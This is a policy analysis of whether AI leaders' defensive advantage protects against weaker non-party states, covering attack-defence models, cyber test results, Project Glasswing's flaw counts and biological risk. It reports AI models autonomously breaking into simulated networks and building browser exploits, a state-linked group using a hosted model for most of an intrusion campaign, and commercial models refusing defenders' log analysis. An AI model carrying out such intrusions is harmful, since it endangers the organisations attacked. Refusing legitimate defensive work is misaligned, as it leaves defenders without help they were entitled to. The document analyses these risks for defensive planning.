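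A defender with twice the attacker's effort does better in every row until there is nothing left to find, but its position still worsens before it improves as capability rises. The same proportional lead therefore gives different amounts of protection at different levels of capability. Members who choose a relative threshold while both sides' tools are crude may find it too lenient a few years later, when the tools have improved. Later still, it may be stricter than they need.

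The same pattern appears in their model of a land invasion. The attacker concentrates its troops at a few points, while the defender must spread its own along the whole front. Enlarging both armies helps the attacker at first. But only so many troops can usefully fight at one point, so a large enough defending army can hold every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. An attacker can walk round a wall that covers half the border, so doubling the wall's length far more than doubles its value.

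Defenders eventually gain the advantage in these models because the number of places to attack is finite and the defender wins wherever it is as well prepared as the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that missile defence is unlikely to meet the conditions for this pattern, but that defence against drone swarms may.

The software result also depends on defenders finding flaws faster than programmers create them. Eric Rescorla had earlier argued that defensive searching achieves little, because a flaw found by a defender is unlikely to be one an attacker has also found. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this holds at low levels of effort but not at high ones. AI tools might also help defenders if both sides' tools find the same flaws, since the attacker's discoveries would then overlap more with the defender's. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-term effect of automated searching is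 ambiguous.

Their analysis is most useful for AI that does more of what attackers and defenders already do. An AI system that invents a new kind of attack adds places to defend, which may return the members to the stage where further progress favours the attacker.

### Ceilings and copies

The leaders' advantage can also disappear when extra capability stops helping. Suppose both sides' models can find every flaw in a program. Even if the leaders' model is far better at mathematics or planning, it has no more flaws to find. Pilz and colleagues observe that at such a performance ceiling, the outcome depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence.

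The balance between attack and defence may favour attack even when capabilities are well below their ceiling. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Designing an agent and curing its effects are different tasks, and a more capable model may not make up for the greater difficulty of finding a cure.

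Leaders at a ceiling can still run many more copies of their model, or run them faster. If the members can run ten copies for each one the non-party runs, they can check ten programs in the time the non-party takes to check one. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a defender with ten times the attacker's effort finds all ten flaws by the time the attacker has found one.

This reply is strongest when the attackers are terrorists or criminals with little compute. A state with its own data centres can also run many copies, and Pilz and colleagues expect well-resourced states to be closer to the frontier in capability. Copies are most useful for work that can be split into many independent pieces. A thousand copies can search a thousand programs at once, but they cannot make a clinical trial finish in a week or persuade a water company to shut down its control system for an update.

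### The chance of deploying first

A defence, however good, doesn't help until someone installs it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a simple way to estimate the chance that this happens in time. The paper is about how a laboratory should release a model that is useful for both attack and defence, but part of it applies directly to a non-party. Selected defenders get the model at once and take time to turn it into working protection. Meanwhile, an adversary tries to obtain a substitute by building, stealing or distilling one, or by downloading someone else's. The defenders' head start is useful only if their protection is working before the adversary has a substitute.

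Commey treats both times as random and exponentially distributed. This means that the chance of finishing in the next week is the same however long the work has already taken. Let *m* be the yearly rate at which defenders deploy, and *s* the yearly rate at which the adversary obtains a substitute. If the laboratory has no plans to release the model publicly, the chance that deployment comes first is:

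m / (m + s)

An average deployment time of 6 months is a rate of 2 a year. If a non-party is 12 months behind on average, its rate is 1 a year, and the chance that the defence is deployed before it catches up is 2/(2 + 1), or 67%. If it is 4 months behind on average, its rate is 3 a year, and the chance is 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. The same calculation gives the other values below.

| Average time to deploy | Adversary 4 months behind | Adversary 12 months behind | Adversary 24 months behind |
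|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 80% | 89% |
| 6 months | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 12 months | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 24 months | 14% | 33% | 50% |

Halving the deployment time helps as much as doubling the lag, since only the ratio of the two matters. This is encouraging for members, who usually have more control over their own hospitals and power companies than over a foreign state's research.

A planned public release lowers the chance, because protection must then also come before the release. The full formula multiplies m / (m + s) by 1 − e^(−(m + s)τ), where τ is the time until release in years. If deployment averages 6 months and the lag is 12 months, releasing the model after 4 months cuts the chance from 67% to 42%.

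These percentages describe one representative deployment. The argument that defences stay ahead requires every possible target of the weaker system to be protected, which is far harder, because an attacker who can choose the target needs only one that isn't ready. Suppose ten power companies each take 6 months on average to get ready, independently of one another, and the non-party is 12 months behind. Each company has a 67% chance of being ready in time, but the chance that all ten are ready is only 27%. With a 4-month lag, it is under 4%.

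These figures also depend on the assumption about timing. If the non-party's lag were exactly 12 months, with no chance of an early arrival, the 67% would rise to 86%. With a lag of exactly 4 months, the 40% would rise to 49%. Members who understand a non-party's programme well might be able to justify using the higher figures, but those worried about theft should prefer the lower ones, because a thief can succeed at any time.

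Commey assumes that the laboratory keeps to its announced plan, that the rates stay constant, and that the two sides' times are independent. The times would not be independent if a leak gave everyone the AI model at once. Commey also treats access as all or nothing, so the analysis cannot represent a substitute that finds software flaws but cannot carry out an intrusion. It also leaves out leaks from the selected defenders and protections that turn out not to work. It does account for separate routes to a substitute, by adding their rates. If a non-party would need an average of 24 months to build a substitute and 24 months to steal one, trying both would reduce its average wait to 12 months.

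### Keeping the best models from defenders

Members might try to protect their lead by tightly controlling their best models. This slows the non-party, but it can also slow the people who would use those models for defence.

Commey calls the problem *asymmetric proliferation*. A state agency can steal a model's parameters or buy access through intermediaries, while a hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software usually can't. If adversaries find substitutes faster than these defenders do, restriction lets the adversaries have the capability for longer than the defenders. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries need about 13 months on average to get a substitute and defenders need about 17. A public release would make little difference to an adversary that was likely to have a substitute soon anyway. Over one year, it would raise the adversary's chance of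 having the capability by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50.

Something like this happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff were investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent and had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried frontier models through commercial services, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. They finished the work with their own copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The company did not name the services that refused, and one incident can't show how often defenders have this problem. But it does show that members can have stronger models than an attacker while the person who needs those models can't use them.

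None of this is a general case for releasing models. Some attackers have no other way to get a comparable capability, so they get nearly the full benefit of a release. Defenders may also find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples they are much faster, and release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to the adversary as to the defender.

Commey compared four release policies at 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and controlled access was best at 18% of them. That share ranged from 8% to 32% when Commey narrowed or widened the ranges of the assumptions, so it is not an estimate of how often control is right. If the non-party already has an adequate substitute, withholding the members' model does not affect that state's capability. Members can then justify withholding it only if preventing misuse by others and avoiding the risk of a release they can never recall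 outweigh what defenders lose. They could reduce that loss by giving vetted defenders access without releasing the model publicly.

### Defences that need no lead

Better access to models provides only part of a society's defence, because much of what protects it is not AI. Toner makes this point about the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads. Stronger models can help members use that time, such as by finding software flaws or monitoring disease. But her examples also include teaching infrastructure operators what attacks to expect, screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing a universal flu vaccine and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

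Members can lengthen the buffer with better forecasts, which let them start preparing defences earlier, and with limited efforts to slow the spread of a capability, which give them more time to finish. Toner favours both, and therefore sees value in a lag of months or years between closed frontier models and equally capable open ones.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to look for such defences. They divide the path from an AI system to its effects into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider consequences. Agreements that limit AI act on the first two steps. *Adaptation* covers everything that reduces the damage once a capability has spread, whether by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying the wider consequences.

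The running example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails tailored to a company's staff, hoping to steal secret designs. The company can help avoid the attack by making staff names and addresses harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and by giving very few people access to the designs. As a remedy, it can keep some false documents on its servers, so that thieves cannot trust what they steal. For attacks on a power grid, remedies include backup generators in hospitals and drills for restarting the supply.

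A company can do all of this without AI, let alone better AI than the attacker has. These measures raise D even when the leaders' systems don't improve. A member state without an AI industry may therefore be well protected, while the state with the best models may be less so because it has put off the work.

Societies may not use the time they have to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. They describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, put it in place and check whether it works. Governments may lack the money or staff for this, and some responses require several countries to act together. Toner is much less optimistic about her own strategy if AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years, and she admits that the buffer for even one danger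 may be too short.

Bernardi and colleagues, like Toner, expect rules aimed at a fixed capability to become impractical as costs fall. They think rules aimed at relative performance may stay workable for longer, but only if combined with adaptation.

### What happens if members halt

The premise that leaders keep advancing no longer holds if an agreement stops its members from building more capable systems. Members give up the performance effect, while the access effect still helps everyone outside. Pilz and colleagues discuss a proposal for leading developers to pause together when they find a capability too dangerous to develop further. They think it would probably work only while few actors have access to such capabilities, because a long pause gives more actors time to catch up.

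A long halt can undermine the earlier premises too. Once a non-party passes the members' level, it will be the first to reach the next dangerous capability. Members may then learn about that capability from spies or from an attack.

Supporters of a halt can reply that members could still use the models they have, since the halt only stops them from training stronger ones. Defences usually trail well behind what the best existing models could support, and members can spend the halt closing that gap. They can search more software for flaws with the same model, and run more copies as computing gets cheaper. They can also continue with every defence that needs no AI. The simple formula in which defences rise by a fraction of the leaders' gains is therefore too pessimistic about a halt, because it assumes that defences stop improving when the leaders stop.

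Suppose, for example, that the members halt at 160 points on some index of capability, and their installed defences can withstand an attack supported by a system at 152. The non-party is at 145 and gains 10 points a year. If the members do nothing, it passes their defences in a little over eight months. If they instead spend a year installing everything their existing models can support, and that raises their defences to 158, the non-party takes almost sixteen months to pass them, about seven months longer.

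In this example, a relative threshold gives the alarm seven months early. Defences trailed the leaders by 8 points when the halt began, so 8 points was the right gap to choose, and the threshold was accurate while the leaders were advancing. After the leaders stop, however, defences keep improving. The non-party comes within 8 points of the leaders after eight months, when defences can still withstand its best system.

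How long members can rely on existing models depends on the danger. If a piece of software has a limited number of flaws and present models can find nearly all of them, members may find and fix them during the halt and no longer need a lead there. But if stronger models keep finding new ways to attack, existing ones will eventually be inadequate for defence. Once the non-party has passed them, members also cannot rehearse against a model as strong as the one they expect to face. An agreement that limits the compute used to run AI, as well as to train it, would restrict how many copies members can run for defence. Members could exempt defensive work from the limit, but inspectors would then have to distinguish it from preparations for attack, and both may involve searching for the same flaws.

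## Cyber attack as a test of whether a lead protects

Cyber attack is the best available test of the argument that leaders' defences stay ahead. Testers can safely have leaders' and followers' models attack the same simulated network and measure how far each one gets. Defenders have also had a head start. Since April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has let selected organisations use a leading model that was closed to most people to search their software for flaws.

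The followers in these tests are Chinese open-weight models, so the results show the least that a non-party is likely to have.

### Two levels of attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and a full attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model starts with access to the network and must do the rest itself. Completing all 32 steps can serve as an absolute threshold.

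Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to cross it, in April 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. In July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded in 1 of 10, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Going by first completions, Kimi K3 was about three months behind Mythos Preview.

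Comparing first completions makes the two sides look closer than they were. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5, and the two most reliable completed the attack in 6 and 7 attempts out of 10. Ten attempts are also very few, so a single success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Whether a low success rate protects anyone depends on the target. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who makes seven independent attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attacker who fails there loses only computing time. On a network that security staff watch closely, one failure might alert them before the next attempt.

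UK AISI and CAISI also used ExploitBench, a harder test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and the model has to turn each one into a working attack. The most severe outcome is that the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved this with about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 with none.

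Kimi K3 had therefore crossed one plausible value of C but was well short of another. Members worried about attacks on small, badly defended firms could have used The Last Ones to set C, and would then have classed a state with Kimi K3 as dangerous from July 2026. Members worried about attacks on well-maintained software would have used ExploitBench instead, and would not yet have classed that state as dangerous.

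A month before these results, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models were closing the gap too fast for restrictions on Mythos to matter. Kimi K3's performance against weakly defended networks partly supports his argument, but Anthropic's restriction still denied people who relied on open models some capability for the harder exploits.

### The lag on cyber tasks

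AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the most careful estimate of the lag, putting open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, in February. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, in November 2025. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

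AISI has less confidence in the longer figure because it has few simulated networks to test on. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than the estimate implies.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the lag will last. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI's estimate of the lag covers how followers matched the models before those jumps. A follower that needs four months to match a small advance may need longer for a large one. The evidence from Kimi K3 is mixed. It repeated Mythos Preview's best-known result within about three months, but less reliably than the leading models could by then, and it could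 not produce the most severe exploits.

Later measurements don't settle the matter. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI's own index puts the lag near the top of AISI's range. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, found what looks like a smaller gap when it tested models on two simulated corporate attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight model from DeepSeek met 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. On the harder scenario, where the model had to get from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21.

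The followers' models were also far cheaper to use. An attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, against $17 to $46 for OpenAI's. An attacker could therefore make at least five attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger, which reduces the leaders' advantage in how many copies they can run.

### A harder network

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built tougher networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no way in. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

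The test left out much of what protects a real company. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, the machines lacked the newest security updates, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, since more money, better supporting software or human help might improve them.

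Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some share of British company networks on their own. He noted, in remarks reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. In terms of the adjusted test, the leaders' best systems (L) have probably passed the level that some organisations' defences can withstand (D), and a follower that matched those systems would have passed it too.

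Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, which would leave members only months to prepare. Building a test for a new capability level can take much of that time. The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, about as long as the lag on cyber tasks, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

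### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has run something close to an experiment on what defenders can do with a head start, which members of an agreement would want to know. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations to search important software for flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). The recipients included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, but Chinese firms could not join. Anthropic admitted more organisations in June. In October it merged the project into a wider programme with three levels of access, which security teams, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers can apply for.

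Between April and July the partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, and Anthropic's own search of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these flaws were of high or critical severity. Anthropic believes the real number is at least five times higher, because the partners' figures come from a survey that only 33 organisations answered. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of patches released so far at over 9,300, or about one for every 14 flaws.

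The security company VulnCheck has tracked Anthropic's own findings, which Anthropic records in a public ledger as it discloses them. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 repairs. Two months later, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counted only 15 more.

| Count | Findings | Repairs |
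|---|---|---|
| Partners' survey and Anthropic's open-source search, October 2026 | over 134,000 | over 9,300 patches |
| VulnCheck's count, September 2026 | 26,153 | 202 |
| VulnCheck's count, November 2026 | 37,966 | 217 |

VulnCheck's count probably misses some repairs, since only 7,349 of the findings in November were public. It also includes findings of little value. Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn another 419, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but by either count far more flaws have been found than repaired.

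*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) estimates the effect of access to Mythos Preview by comparing 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The comparison assumes that, without Project Glasswing, the number of flaws each group disclosed would have grown at the same proportional rate. Under that assumption, any extra growth among the 13 firms is the effect of access.

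According to a post summarising the results, which Mediafax reproduces, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than they otherwise would have, or some 36 extra per firm each month. The gain was only about 40% when compared with 26 large firms outside China, which are probably more like them. Independent researchers who had been earning rewards for finding flaws in the 13 firms' products moved on to other companies' software, so some of the benefit may have reached firms without access. But the study counts disclosed flaws, and more disclosures do not necessarily mean fewer successful attacks.

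### Why repair is slower than discovery

A flaw remains useful to attackers until someone installs a fix. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, divide the work leading to a released fix into five parts: producing a candidate report, checking that the flaw is real, showing how serious it is, preparing a fix, and reviewing and releasing it. AI has made candidate reports very easy to produce. It can help with the later work too, but people still have to check that a change is safe to release, and volunteer projects have few people to do this.

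Suppose a project has 40 hours of volunteer time a week. One report in five is genuine, each report takes 2 hours to check, and each genuine flaw takes another 10 hours to fix and release. Finding a genuine flaw takes 10 hours of checking, so each repair takes 20 hours and the project completes two a week. It still completes two if reports rise from 50 a week to 5,000. If reports improve so that two in five are genuine, each repair takes 15 hours and the project completes between two and three a week. If AI also halves the time needed to fix a flaw and release the fix, the project completes four.

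Slow repair can cancel a lead in discovery. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of flaw-finding assumes that once a defender finds a flaw, an attacker can no longer use it. If the defender repairs only a share *f* of what it finds, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws becomes:

a × (n − f × d) / n

Suppose there are ten flaws (*n* = 10), and the attacker puts in 4 units of effort (*a* = 4) and the defender 8 (*d* = 8). If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker can expect 0.8 usable flaws. If the defender repairs half of what it finds, the attacker can expect 2.4, the same as if the defender had put in only 4 units of effort but repaired everything it found. If the defender repairs one in 14, the attacker can expect 3.8, close to the 4 it could expect with no defender.

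Repairs can even help a follower for a while. Open-source developers may publish a fix before users receive the update, and the fix reveals information about the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to build working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) add in *The Epoch Brief* that the model did this autonomously in a controlled test.

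This weakens the claim that a stronger system can blunt attacks made with a weaker one. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index, but it did not have to find the flaws itself. If leaders' models find more flaws and developers publish more fixes, a follower has more fixes to work from. Users are safe only once the update reaches them. Lee's test also suggests that Kimi K3's failure on ExploitBench soon became a poor guide to what open models can do, although the two tests involve different browsers and tasks.

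Some defenders do keep up. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026. It credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the flaws fixed in one release, and rated 180 of these as high severity. Pesoli and colleagues point out that Mozilla had connected AI to an existing system for testing software, removing duplicate reports, and checking and releasing fixes. Few volunteer projects have a similar system.

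Automation may also speed up the writing of fixes. In a contest that DARPA, the American defence research agency, concluded in 2025, seven teams' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at about $152 per fix. The organisers arranged for the tools to be free to everyone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. However, the contest ran in a simulated environment, so nobody had to interrupt a working service to install the fixes.

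### Organisations that fix flaws late

Averages hide large differences between organisations. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term *trailing-edge organisations* for those that depend on old software, have too few security staff and install updates slowly. Many have escaped harm because attacking them was not worth a skilled attacker's time.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection. Cheaper attacks make less valuable targets worth attacking, because an attempt that costs a few dollars is worth making even for a small chance of a small reward. AI also shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so a trailing-edge organisation that caught up with today's best defenders might still be too slow. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days.

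Early access to a leading model helps these organisations least. A hospital with no security staff may qualify for Anthropic's programme but would have nobody to act on the results. It benefits indirectly when its suppliers repair their products, but only after it installs the updates. Some of its equipment may be too old to update, and the NCSC advises replacing such systems or taking them offline.

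Whole countries can have a similar problem. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that states without a leading developer depend on access that another government can revoke. This happened in June 2026, when an American licensing directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Even if the leaders belong to an agreement, some other members may be unable to use their systems.

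Using better models to find software flaws also doesn't close the other ways into a network. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures for 2025 from the telecommunications company Verizon, in which attackers got in through a software flaw in 20% of breaches, by misusing login details in 22% and through deceptive messages in 16%. Much of the protection against the last two needs no AI. The NCSC recommends stronger login methods, tested backups and practice in isolating and restoring systems, and Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice is new.

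### Contests and earlier bug-finding tools

Direct contests between AI agents have not shown a clear advantage for attackers, although the difficulties of repair might suggest one. *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computers. Defending agents repaired a flaw in 54% of cases, while attacking agents gained initial entry in 28%.

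The defenders lost their advantage under stricter conditions. They succeeded in 24% of cases when they also had to keep the service running, and in 15% when they had to prevent every intrusion as well. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28%, but with so few contests, a real difference could easily go undetected. The agents were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

Neither side in these contests had a clearly stronger system, so they tested parity rather than a lead. A defender with a better model should do better than these agents did. But the strictest condition is the most realistic for a company that cannot switch off its services or tolerate even one serious break-in.

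Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more hopeful because of the effects of earlier technology. They argue that automated bug-finding software has helped defenders more than attackers, although both have had access to it. A developer can run the software on its own code before release and after every change, so an attacker sees the product only after the developer has removed the flaws that were easiest to find.

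If the same holds for AI, defenders may only need good tools at about the same time as attackers, and the discipline to use them, rather than a lead. Keeping models away from a non-party would then matter less than getting them to every developer of important software.

Exploit prices are consistent with this, at least for the best-defended products. Pesoli and colleagues report that in 2024 one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for an undisclosed way into an iPhone, and that prices had risen as manufacturers improved their security. If widely available bug-finding tools had mainly helped attackers, such exploits should have become easier to produce and therefore cheaper.

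However, the older tools mostly found places where a program failed, and turning a failure into a reliable attack still took scarce expertise. The need for that expertise protected organisations that were slow to install patches. It protects them less when models can complete an attack unaided, as the best ones do on ExploitBench. Past experience with bug-finding tools is therefore a better guide for companies such as Mozilla than for a hospital running old equipment.

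### The premises applied to cyber attack

Leaders have reached every level in these tests before open-weight models did, but they have not always had sole use of the capability, because attackers can use their hosted models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used one of its models against about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. For attackers with such access, the lag of four to seven months doesn't matter until the developer cuts them off.

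Recognition has been reasonably quick. In the month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that the model had completed The Last Ones. A stronger system also helps defenders by finding flaws before a weaker one can. The least supported premise is that members install the resulting protection everywhere in time. If the lag is five and a half months, the middle of AISI's range, Commey's formula gives an 85% chance of being ready first to an organisation that takes a month on average to install protection, and a 31% chance to one that takes a year.

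Some of the present difficulty may be temporary. In October 2026 developers disclosed so many critical flaws that commentators called the month "Black October", and the people who respond to attacks were under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) takes the strain as a sign that people are working hard to repair the internet, and expects the rise in known flaws to level off eventually. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model the difficulty is also temporary, but only if defenders remove old flaws faster than programmers create new ones, and the repair figures so far don't show that happening.

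D therefore varies more between organisations than from year to year. A relative threshold of several months may be adequate for a company that can repair hundreds of flaws in a month. An absolute threshold is more appropriate for organisations that take a year to install an update, and on the evidence of The Last Ones, open-weight models crossed that threshold in July 2026. A single relative threshold for cyber attack would suit the organisations that need protection least, unless members based it on how long their slowest essential services take to install repairs.

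## Biological weapons and harms that need no parity

A company can close a flaw in its network by installing an update, even if many companies are slow to do so. Nobody can update the immune systems of a whole population in the same way. Biological weapons are therefore the main example for people who think a non-party can be dangerous however far behind it is. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some level of AI capability is enough to cause mass harm to society as it now is.
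2. Society does not become less vulnerable merely because someone else has a better model.
3. The cost of reaching that level falls over time.
4. If enough people or states reach it, some of them will be hostile or careless.

If all four premises hold, danger begins at a fixed level of capability and grows as more actors reach it, however capable the leading systems are by then. Evidence on falling training costs supports the third premise well, but the other three are more contested.

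### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He starts with the lucky fact that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make a bomb.

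Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the knowledge. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the people it shut out would have wondered why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. The government also could not have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom describes a milder outcome, in which people abandon many cities and live under constant surveillance, and a worse one, in which factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

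His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

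- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups on their territory from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

An agreement that a major AI state can refuse to join leaves the second feature in place.

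Bostrom calls the danger in his story a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that those few people make devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can meet this definition even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a biological agent that would kill billions after a single release, only one such team would have to succeed to cause devastation. A model that helps only modestly with biology could therefore be more dangerous than one that helps a great deal with hacking.

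Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns of the dangers of relying too heavily on governance as the remedy.

Even on Bostrom's account, a fixed capability does not necessarily stay dangerous forever, because later technology can end a period of vulnerability by making it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. His position is therefore closer to a threshold adjusted for defences than to a purely absolute one.

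### The number of holders

Simple arithmetic shows why the fourth premise matters. Suppose *n* people or states hold a dangerous capability, and each has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.1%, the formula gives these results.

| Holders | Chance within one year | Chance within ten years |
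|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Nobody has measured *p*, and the result depends heavily on it. If *p* were one in a million per year, even 1,000 holders would produce a risk of only 0.1% a year.

Past experience points to a low value. Successful biological attacks are very rare, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will change this by giving malicious but otherwise average people access to expert intelligence. If he is right, the historical rate is a poor guide, because it mostly reflects how few of the people with the motive had the skill. Some groups have clearly had the motive, since Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group Al-Qaeda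 both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a war or a new method of removing a model's safeguards could make many holders more dangerous at once. Suppose that in one year out of ten, each of 1,000 holders has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and no chance in the other nine. Each holder's average annual chance is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year falls from 63% to 10%. The bad year, however, would have about ten catastrophes on average. Imitation would also cluster attacks, and Bostrom expects a first attack to give more people the idea.

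Assuming the same rate for every holder may make little difference to the total. If ten of the 1,000 holders each have a 10% chance and the other 990 have none, the yearly risk is 65%, almost the same as before. But members could then remove the risk by stopping those ten, if they could find them. The order in which holders gain the capability also matters. If the first ten are cautious governments and the next 990 are anonymous users of a downloaded model, the risk may rise much faster than the number of holders.

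### Better models and vaccines

The second premise is roughly right for biology, but it is too strong if it means that better models don't help at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise in which five biologists, paired with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of the plant-disease specialists from those of the general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

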